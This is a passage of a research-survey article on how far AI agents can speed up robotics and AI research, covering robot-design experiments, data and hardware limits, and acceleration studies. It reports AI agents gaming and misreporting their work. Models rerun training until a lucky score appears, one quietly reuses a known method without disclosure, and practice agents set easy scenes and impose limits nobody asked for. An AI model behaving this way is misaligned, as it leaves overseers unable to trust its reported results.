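Live control was slow, with a test attempt taking a median of 12.8 minutes across both models, compared with 3.8 minutes for the finished programs. Astra took 38 minutes to push the T-shaped block into place, while its program took about eight. The improvement in live scores was large, but the scores are imprecise because they come from one practice run per model and five scenes per task. A laboratory that wants a reusable policy would still need the program or a trained network.

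Success in practice was a poor predictor of success in the tests. Practice on most tasks ended early if an agent succeeded ten times in a row, which happened six times. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten of the person's scenes, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had reset the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. For example, Opus 5 had to turn the T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of its 64 practice attempts, but in 6 of the 10 test scenes.

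Wang and colleagues examined 116 failures and found that none of the tasks was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the program stopped because of a limit the agent itself had set, typically after a single bad experience. For example, Fable 5.1 decided that an arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres, but the arm could have reached 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees.

The agents could also waste a lot of time. In the spelling task, Opus 5 knocked the S off the table in the fourth hour, and later the E and the R. It noted that it couldn't complete the word, but kept practising for another seven and a half hours. A person in the room would have picked up the letters. Even without such accidents, the robots spent only 34% to 42% of the practice time attempting tasks.

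However, an agent could sometimes learn a difficult skill quickly. Working only with the physical machine, Fable 5.1 within two and a half hours got a robot hand with 22 joints to type random digits on a number pad at more than five keys a second.

### RoboBuilder

The first three experiments improved software for existing robots. In RoboBuilder, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agents design the body as well. They choose from about 3,000 toy-brick parts, motors and a battery box, and can sometimes add a 3D-printed part of their own. They also write a timed sequence of motor speeds, which runs without sensors. The robot must cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw, at one of three difficulty levels. When a design succeeds in simulation, people build it and run it on a physical course.

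The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed its tests, but when the researchers built them, none crossed the physical course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted away from each other. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 improve the simulator. The agent asked for measurements, such as how much weight a joint could hold before it gave way. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the load used in the simulator. The agent also compared simulated runs with videos of real ones and added missing effects, such as gears that slip and a battery whose voltage drops. The improved simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including nine of the ten that the researchers had set aside for checking.

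Four agents, based on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then each attempted all ten obstacles at every level.

| Level | Tasks solved in simulation, out of 40 | Those whose robots crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) |

Across the two easier levels, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked when people built them. The agents then watched videos of the 18 that failed and redesigned them. One round of this cut the failures to five and raised the success rate to 93%. In one case, a robot's spoked wheels spun in place against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed in the same way, then replaced the mechanism with slower, stronger wheel-legs. The new robot crossed the ridge.

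The rise from zero to 73% doesn't measure exactly how much the simulator improved, because the robots tested before and after had different designs. The redesigned robots also faced the same obstacle again, and Nehme and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to redesigning after watching the failure rather than to correcting the simulator. A robot counted as successful if it crossed once in up to three tries. Even so, the agents outperformed a conventional search through the same parts, which solved none of the tasks with the same number of simulations. But no agent designed a single robot that could cross more than six of the ten obstacles, because hanging from a rope requires a very different body from climbing a wall.

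People did all the building. The researchers estimate that assembling, repairing and testing 135 robots took 240 hours, or a little under two hours per robot, and printing the custom parts took another 106 hours of machine time. The agents, by comparison, ran 16,427 simulations. These robots are also far simpler than a robot hand or a humanoid. The agents chose among existing motors rather than designing new ones, and no robot had to last through months of use.

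### Which steps still need people

The table shows who did each part of the loop on the physical robots.

| Step | Project Fetch, 2026 | ENPIRE | SEAR | RoboBuilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | People | People | People | People |
| Resetting the scene | Hardly needed | Programs that agents wrote and people assessed | Agents in practice, people in the final tests | People |
| Running the robot | Agent, with a person approving commands | Agents | Agents | People |
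| Checking the result | People | Programs that agents wrote from people's examples | Automatic judge, with a person confirming the final tests | People |
| Revising the code or design | Agent | Agents | Agents | Agents |

AI agents have taken over the revising in all four cases. With some human help, they can also reset scenes and check results for small tabletop tasks. ENPIRE and the practice sessions in SEAR come close to automated research in the strict sense, since the agents chose, ran and interpreted their own experiments, but only to work out how to get one robot to do one task. People still decided which tasks were worth doing, built and maintained the machines, and, in SEAR, provided the difficult test scenes that exposed the agents' overconfidence.

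None of the four compares how fast a whole research programme moves with and without AI. The 2025 half of Project Fetch had a randomly chosen team without AI, but it lasted a day and involved two teams of beginners. ENPIRE's comparison with a human-assisted method covers one task. A proper comparison would give similar groups of roboticists the same robots and open problem, let only some groups use agents, and measure how many months each group took to solve it. That total would have to include the time people spent building reset tools and repairing robots.

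RoboBuilder gives a rough idea of how much that time could matter. In the main round of designing, the four agents could work in parallel, and the slowest needed about 82 hours for its 30 tasks. People then needed about 156 hours to build and test the 87 robots from the benchmark. If one person did all the building and testing after the agents had finished, the two stages would take about 238 hours, and by the bottleneck formula, infinitely fast agents would make that only about 1.5 times faster. More builders would shorten it further, and so would agents whose designs needed fewer parts. The typical successful robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest successful design for the same task.

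## Limits set by data, physical tests and robot bodies

The RoboBuilder agents could design robots faster than people could build and test them. *And then we get the robots*, an essay in Inference Magazine, gives reasons to expect this kind of gap to last. It criticizes most accounts of an intelligence explosion for predicting that capable robots will soon follow but not explaining which problems would have to be solved first.

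A company can test on computers whether a new AI researcher is better than the last one, but testing whether an automated roboticist has designed a better learning algorithm requires running robots, which costs more and takes longer. AI may therefore not improve robots' algorithms as quickly as it improves its own. Robots' bodies are also a limit. One writer argues that even with a perfect simulator and the best possible algorithm, today's robots could not do everything people do, because their hands are weak and have little sense of touch. Better hands and muscles need new materials, which researchers have to make and test.

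The writer expects powerful AI to reduce the number of rounds of building and testing, but not to zero. The size of the reduction depends on how many design questions AI can answer with a physics simulation. For example, an agent might choose the magnets for a robot's shoulder by weighing strength against durability and ease of manufacture, but only if the simulation models all three accurately.

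### Why robots have no equivalent of internet text

Developers of language models started with text that people had already written for other purposes. They pay to select and clean it, but *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they never had to recreate each sentence by operating a machine. A robot needs to learn from matched records of camera images, motor commands, gripper contact and the outcome of each attempt. Hardly anyone had a reason to make such records before robots could learn from them, so most of them have to be made by running a robot or a simulator.

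The roboticist Ken Goldberg, in *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, converted the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into time and got about 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese start-up ACE Robotics, estimated that the whole robot industry had roughly 100,000 hours of data, or about 11 years, according to Reuters' *ACE Robotics says robot brains will have ChatGPT moment* (2026). His estimate is probably too low, since the electronics maker Xiaomi alone had by then gathered more than 100,000 hours, and Wang was promoting his own company's way of collecting more. Even a million hours would be only about 0.1% of Goldberg's figure.

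The comparison shows how unusual the position of language models was, but not how much data a robot needs. Nobody knows how much a robot would need to do any household job it was given.

### What more computing would do

Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train 26 robot manipulation models, in a survey that ran to July 2025. The largest typically used about 1% as much as the largest AI models of any kind. That figure includes training any language or vision model that the robot model was built on, so the robot-specific part is much smaller. The most robot-specific training Epoch found was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Grok 4, a general model from xAI, took about 5,000 times as many. Epoch left out some important systems, including Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their computing closely enough.

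Many of the strongest robot models came from laboratories that also train far bigger general models. Epoch therefore suspects that scarce data and the limits of robot hardware, rather than a lack of chips or of willingness to use them, keep developers from making good use of more computing. If those constraints eased, developers could use a hundred times more computing for robot models without waiting for more chips, and robots might improve quickly for a while. After this one-off catch-up, computing for robot models would again grow only as fast as it does for other AI.

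*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) tested data and model size separately. It trained versions of a VLA on up to 20,000 hours of recordings and tried them on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms the robot had never seen. The success rate was 26% with no such recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. The paper concluded from errors on held-out recordings that the amount of data was the main bottleneck. The robot trials were less clear-cut, since doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 percentage points, while doubling the model from about 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters added 14 and doubling it again added 4. More computing evidently helps up to a point, which comes early when there is little data.

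Epoch's figure also predates general models that can move an arm well by themselves. Epoch counts all the training of any network that affects a robot's actions, so the total for an arm steered by GPT-6 Astra includes all the computing used to train that frontier model. Direct control therefore lets robots use frontier computing without collecting robot data first, though Astra was slow and imprecise in tests.

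### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the best-matched data because the recordings come from the robot that will use them. But every hour of it requires a robot and a person, and many hours produce no usable data. In some Chinese training centres, an operator may repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean recording, according to the September 2026 Reuters report *Founder of Chinese startup Spirit AI says robot brains set for 2027*.

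Spirit AI, the start-up in that report, records much of its data without robots, using about 1,000 contractors who wear data-collection equipment in homes and on production lines. At its Beijing offices, a reporter watched dozens of young people wearing sensors repeatedly open fridges, unlock safes and cut vegetables. Gao Yang, the company's co-founder, said that "dirty data" with more varied motions made its models improve faster. He expected a breakthrough in robot brains around mid-2027, but the company thinks robots could take at least eight years to reach homes because data is scarce.

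Xiaomi's 100,000 hours also came from people, who did the tasks with a handheld gripper and a camera. Xiaomi then trained the model on a further 10,000 hours, mostly recorded on robots, so that it could work with actual robot bodies. People normally have to cut such recordings into clips and describe each one, which is slow. Xiaomi instead used a general-purpose vision-language model, which captioned the entire collection in about two weeks.

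Ordinary video of human hands is cheaper still, but it doesn't record robot commands or forces. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team converted 1,933 hours of it into 24,808 hours of synthetic recordings for 15 different two-armed robots. That is more than twice the 11,420 hours of robot data in the same collection. But each hour of video became about 13 hours of recordings that repeat the same human movements, so variety grew much less than volume. *UniWAM* (2026) paired between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data with equal amounts of human video. The video began to help only at about 1,000 hours of each, and helped more as the amounts grew. If that holds generally, human video makes robot data more useful but can't replace it.

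Simulation would be the cheapest source of data if it were accurate. Gao told Reuters that simulators handle rigid objects well but still have trouble with flexible ones such as electric cables. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) also finds that the gap between simulation and reality is worst in tasks that depend on contact. Several companies are training world models, networks that generate video of what would happen next in a scene. The writer in Inference Magazine finds it much easier to imagine these helping with planning and coarse movement than with fine control of the fingers.

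Robots can also collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg works with, has 200,000 hours of recordings from machines that have sorted 100 million parcels. Goldberg considers this the most practical route, and it pays for itself, unlike Google's "arm farm", where robots attempted tasks around the clock until Google closed the project. But it yields data only on jobs that robots already do well enough to sell, and data from sorting parcels is of little use for teaching robots to handle shirts.

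Money could fix some of the shortage by paying people to record data. If a person records 2,000 hours a year, Goldberg's 876 million hours would take about 440,000 people one year. ACE's plan is smaller. Wang wants tens of millions of hours within two years, recorded by workers wearing lightweight sensors on real production lines. Recording 20 million hours in that time would take 5,000 full-time people, which is a large payroll but requires no scientific breakthrough.

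It is unclear how much all that recording will help. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), researchers at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot increased their model's training data from 300 to 30,000 hours and tested it on 100 physical tasks it had not practiced, with unfamiliar objects and scenes. The success rate rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, or about 13.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. If every further tenfold increase added as much, reaching 90% would take roughly 75 million hours. This estimate is crude, because success rates usually level off near the top and a better method could increase the gain from more data.

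Choosing data better might bring that number down a lot. AgiBot's model tended to do better at skills its data covered better, with a correlation of 0.80 between coverage and success. A second type of robot, which supplied less than 2% of the data, improved from 13.4% to 31.1%, so the model could use much of what it learned from one body on another. The survey proposes letting current models identify the skills they lack and pick what to record next. This is research work that an AI could do all day without using a robot.

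### Hands, muscles and skin

A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. Inference Magazine compares this with one robot hand advertised with 17 touch sensors and another, from the humanoid maker Unitree, with 94. An average man can lift 20 kg or more with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the five-fingered Shadow hand carries 4 kg.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued in September 2025 that more data of the present kind won't teach humanoids dexterity. Humanoid companies hope to collect a great many examples and let a network learn the rest, as worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had first worked out what to feed the network. Speech systems use signal processing that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks have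 a structure modelled on animal vision. Text is an old technology for storing language. Film of hands at work shows how the fingers moved but not what they felt, and nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back.

His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match lying on the table, and took about four times as long.

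Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and says investors ask him why anyone would buy those when humanoids are coming. Part of his case has weakened. He cited fifteen everyday challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the start-up Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set a harder list, which had not been completed as of July 2026. So robots can do more without a sense of touch than Brooks implied, though a few successful demonstrations don't show that they can do it dependably.

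Brooks's point about missing data still stands, and the data problem is tied to the robot's body because a company can't collect touch data without good touch sensors. He praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records data from its touch sensors, while the wearer feels the forces at the joints.

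ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, is paying to develop robot parts that don't exist yet. Inference Magazine's list of them includes three kinds of skin. One group has a material that conducts better as the force on it increases, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors. Another locates pressure from voltage changes across a sheet that always conducts. A third measures changes in a magnetic field.

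ARIA also funds alternatives to the electric motor, which produces little turning force for its weight, reacts slowly and works badly at the size of a finger joint. One design puts droplets of liquid between electrodes, and the layers squeeze together when a current flows. Another uses a braided sleeve to make muscles driven by air or liquid contract more precisely. A third is a rubbery material that shortens like a muscle, but so far only at a very high voltage. Three more projects aim to use fewer gearboxes, for instance with clutches that let several joints share a gearbox.

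AI could suggest where to put sensors in a robot's skin or search through candidate materials. But the models that search for materials learn from measurements, and someone has to make and measure the samples.

### The teleoperation argument

A reader of the essay objected that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, and that AI would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent if it couldn't do at least as well. On this view, an intelligence explosion would immediately make every robot as useful as it is with a skilled operator, and nobody would need to invent new robot algorithms first.

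Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues more fully in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware "is not the bottleneck". He points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. A machine doesn't need a hand to use a tool, because a factory can bolt the tool to its arm. Even Brooks describes how parcel companies avoided the need for a better robot hand by adopting softer packaging that suction cups could grab more easily.

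Xiaomi's handheld grippers also support Binder's view. People used them to record 100,000 hours of tasks in homes, shops, offices and factories, so a simple gripper is enough for a great deal of work. But people supplied the arm, the wrist and the sense of force, so the recordings support the claim about grippers better than the claim about whole robots.

A teleoperated demonstration shows that a robot body can do a task once, but not how often it would fail or how long it would take in routine use. An operator might need 50 tries to get the one clean movement shown in the video. Some of the failures come from lag or clumsy controls, which AI could avoid, and others come from the machine itself. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says operators usually lack force from the wrists, fine control of single fingers, any sense of touch, and precision better than about 1 to 3 cm. AI could plausibly manage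 all the fingers at once and aim more accurately, but it could not feel a slipping screw through a finger that has no sensor.

Binder accepts that teleoperation shows only the minimum a robot's body can do. The remotely controlled humanoids he looked at loaded dishwashers and folded laundry slowly and clumsily, and none did heavy work. He thinks this is mostly because companies are aiming at homes, where safety matters more than strength. The recordings he checked of simpler manipulators also rarely included tools or forceful work, and he isn't sure how much of that reflects a real limit rather than the researchers' interests.

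The example of the numbed fingers fits both views. The woman did light the match, and Binder notes that people with anaesthetised fingertips can still hold a brimming glass without spilling. Lack of touch seems to reduce speed and reliability more often than it makes a task impossible. The loss is acceptable for some jobs, since a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed, but for 24 hours a day, does three-quarters of the work a person does in an eight-hour shift. For other jobs it is too great, because a machine that drops one part in twenty needs a person standing beside it.

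### How much work needs hands

If touch and dexterity will lag, it matters how much work depends on them. In July 2026 Binder estimated this for an economy that only builds more of itself, meaning robots, chips, power plants, and the mines and factories that supply them. He used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to find which occupations it would employ. Most services drop out, because building robots doesn't require waiters or lawyers. He then split each occupation into activities using O*NET, a US government database of what workers do. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by the capabilities a machine would need to do them.

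| Type of work | Share | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible remotely | Over half | AI doing records, paperwork and coordination |
| Operating machines such as cranes and trucks | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading gauges and inspecting parts | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and other new machines |

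Binder sorted the activities by judging what AI as capable as a human remote worker could do, and didn't test any machine on them. He weighted them by number of people rather than time spent, so a five-minute form can count as much as an afternoon of welding. A single job also often mixes the types of activity. If AI instantly did everything except the manual third, the bottleneck formula would limit output per worker to about three times its original level.

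About half of that manual third is factory work, which Binder expects to be the easiest to automate because engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Another 32% is field work such as construction, which is heavier but mostly doesn't need fine movements, though he didn't grade the construction tasks one by one. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair, which is hard to automate because breakdowns vary and the broken part is often hard to reach.

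Binder is least sure about limp materials and about work done by feel where the robot can't see, such as fastening a connector behind a flange. Wiring is one of the last parts of a car that workers still assemble almost entirely by hand, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*. Sewing poses a similar problem, and some manufacturers chemically stiffen the cloth so that robots can handle it like sheet metal. Binder guesses that an attempt to automate everything today would fail on a few per cent of tasks, and that a larger share could be automated only awkwardly. His estimate that such an automated economy could double its output roughly every year assumes that people do the remaining tasks or that products are redesigned to avoid them.

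### What AI research could lift, and how fast

The quickest gains should come from using existing data and robot bodies better. AI can label recordings, choose what to record next and design networks that learn more from each hour of data, and developers can check much of this on stored data before a robot moves. A better general model can also control existing arms. The gap between what a robot can do alone and what it can do with a skilled operator is a fair measure of how much software could still add, and that gap is large for many two-fingered arms. The first visible result of automated research would then be existing robots doing more kinds of work.

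The amount of data would grow more slowly. Thousands of people can record at once, so collection time depends mainly on money and hiring, and AI can shorten it by needing fewer hours of recordings. Simulators of cables, cloth and friction would also improve over a few years of steady work. In RoboBuilder, an agent repaired a poor simulator after people measured the real parts. Laboratories could repeat this for one material after another, with AI doing the modelling and people or robots doing the measuring.

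Running several robots at once can speed up some reliability tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row. At a minute per attempt, that is 50 hours for one robot or five hours for ten. Parallel testing works for picking and packing, where attempts are short and the robots are very similar.

New skins, muscles and hands are the slowest to develop, because they have to be built before anyone can test them, and wear shows up only with use. If making a new skin and wearing it out takes six months, and each round depends on the last, a five-year soft takeoff has time for ten rounds. Better AI could make each round more useful. A three-month hard takeoff would end before the first skin had worn out.

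## Whether AI research and robotics have sped up so far

If building and testing limit how fast robotics advances, agents that write good code may not have sped it up yet. To show that they had, researchers would need to measure a rise in the rate of progress over long enough to rule out a one-off gain. They would also need to know what similar laboratories achieved without AI, because other changes, such as a surge of investment, could speed up robotics. Finally, they would need evidence linking the rise to AI, such as records of which jobs it did and how long those jobs used to take.

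In 2024 one paper seemed to offer nearly all of this for materials science, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by the MIT economics student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described a large company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. These figures are not evidence for or against acceleration. The design described in the paper was good, but no real study of robotics seems to have used it.

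### Benchmark scores

Progress is easiest to measure in AI models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores on each of four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. The paper then checked how well each curve predicted later scores.

Three of the measures showed an acceleration: Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; a set of mathematics tests; and the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Two straight lines predicted the results best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then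 improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the scores best, with no change of pace. This may be because developers did not train their models for such conditions. But only about a year of scores came from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

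The timing of the acceleration matters more for robotics than its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth became 90% faster in its index in April 2024 and 40% faster in METR's time horizons in October 2024. AI agents could do very little research in 2024, and people developed the reasoning models, so this acceleration isn't evidence of what happens when AI does the research. The three measures also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, which makes it much easier to train a model by trial and error. For most robot tasks, somebody has to build such a check first.

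Measures of this kind also lack a fixed unit, a problem that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares to a missing thermometer. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but ten more points on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. A claim that AI is accelerating therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Time horizons have become hard to estimate too. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, and METR considered none of them robust. METR (2026) explained that the result depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated certain attempts.

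### What drives the improvement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Faster research would matter less if bigger training runs explained most of that growth. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

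One of his comparisons uses "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These differences in score came from later training, much of it reinforcement learning.

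This supports the second premise, that automating research would make general-purpose AI improve faster, because research evidently matters a lot. But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the shortage that the researchers interviewed by Forethought expected.

### Inside Anthropic

The best attempt to link faster progress to AI itself came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of the non-profit spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.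 METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger figure from informal polls, in which employees said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. Both figures could still be right, since by the bottleneck formula a 12-fold gain on a little under half of the work that sets the pace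 would make the whole about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The faster pace is also hard to see in released products. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that judging by public models alone, one could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. When METR included unreleased models, the estimated speedup rose to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published. METR added that its baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

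Still, Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who devised the thought experiment about slow and automated companies, had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

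### Comparisons without AI

METR's work at Anthropic compared two periods, so changes other than AI could have affected the result. Randomly assigning people or tasks avoids this problem. In a trial between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had believed that AI was making them faster, which is a good reason to distrust polls about how much AI speeds people up.

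A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten people who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other programmers refused to take part, partly for the same reason and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

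So the 19% slowdown is a sound result for early 2025 but a poor guide to late 2026. Both trials are also weak evidence about research, because fixing a bug in a familiar project is a different job from choosing an experiment.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90%. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26% comes from Anthropic's own index, and the company has an interest in the result.

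### Whole research projects

In 2026, researchers tested twice whether AI agents could do an entire piece of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of these tests, from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers chose a recent method for training language models, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, to invent one as good, and gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time.

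GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. The gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 got 2% in the full report by Owen (2026), which is no useful improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by luck, even though their own notes indicated that this was misleading. People would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

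Newer models did better, but the test was no longer fair because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after some bad experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so these models have trouble both finding new ideas and carrying out known ones.

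Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a looser task. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments to write its own paper on each question. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

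The agents began with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-built datasets and took the weak results as proof that the ideas were wrong. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it. Other AI systems, asked for feedback, spotted many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers bad enough that these limitations hardly matter.

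These failures are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because people there still pick the questions and notice when an approach is hopeless, and they have stronger models than the public ones in these tests. The tests do count against the idea that AI could already do the whole job. For robotics, the same weakness would matter most in deciding which approach to abandon. ENPIRE and SEAR didn't test that decision, because people had chosen the tasks and success was easy to define.

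### What robots could do in early 2026

Robotics has no equivalent of Epoch's index, so the best overall picture comes from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI that assessed 14 tasks in February 2026. It counted only robots that act without human control, which leaves out most industrial robots because they repeat programmed movements.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
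| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses, inspecting things under water |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting keys and other small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
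| Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use, but only one of the 11 object-handling tasks had. A robot can safely be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the company can design the warehouse around the robot and because the job is simple. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

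The main gap was in transferring skills to new tasks and places, as most of the demonstrations used a robot trained for that particular task in that particular place. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. Laundry was one of the exceptions. Another of the company's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, with a success rate of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. The most reliable laundry robot, from the start-up DYNA, had a much narrower job. It folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate.

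Robots look much less capable on other tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Both results can be accurate, because folding towels for a laundry has little in common with looking after a home.

Some of the survey's ratings are probably out of date, since it came out before GPT-6 Astra. More importantly, it records what robots could do at one time, so it can't show whether the rate of progress has changed. If Epoch assessed the same tasks every February, the number that moved up a stage each year would give a rough rate.

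### Races and the Humanoid Olympics

There are also signs of rapid progress in robotics. The best time for a humanoid robot over 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds to 8.86 seconds in about a year, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Physical Intelligence quickly completed most of the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of everyday challenges devised by Benjie Holson. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to need a sense of force.

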